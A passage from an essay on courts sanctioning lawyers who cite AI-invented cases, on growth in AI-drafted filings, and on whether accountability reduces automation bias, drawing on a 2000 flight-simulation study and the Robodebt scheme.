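Such cases have kept coming, and Williams puts the number in Charlotin's database at more than 2,293. That total is cumulative and would rise even if lawyers were becoming more careful, so its growth doesn't show that sanctions don't work. Lawyers are also using AI much more. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share flagged by AI-detection software rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. With that much growth, the number of new entries could have risen even if each user had become several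 times less likely to cite an invented case.

Some experimental evidence suggests that accountability helps. In a flight simulation study that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students showed less automation bias when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. That supports judging reviewers on accuracy instead of volume, which was the measure Robodebt's managers used. But those students could check the automated aid against reliable instruments. An analyst with two minutes and no access to the regulation can't make an equivalent check, even under threat of a fine.
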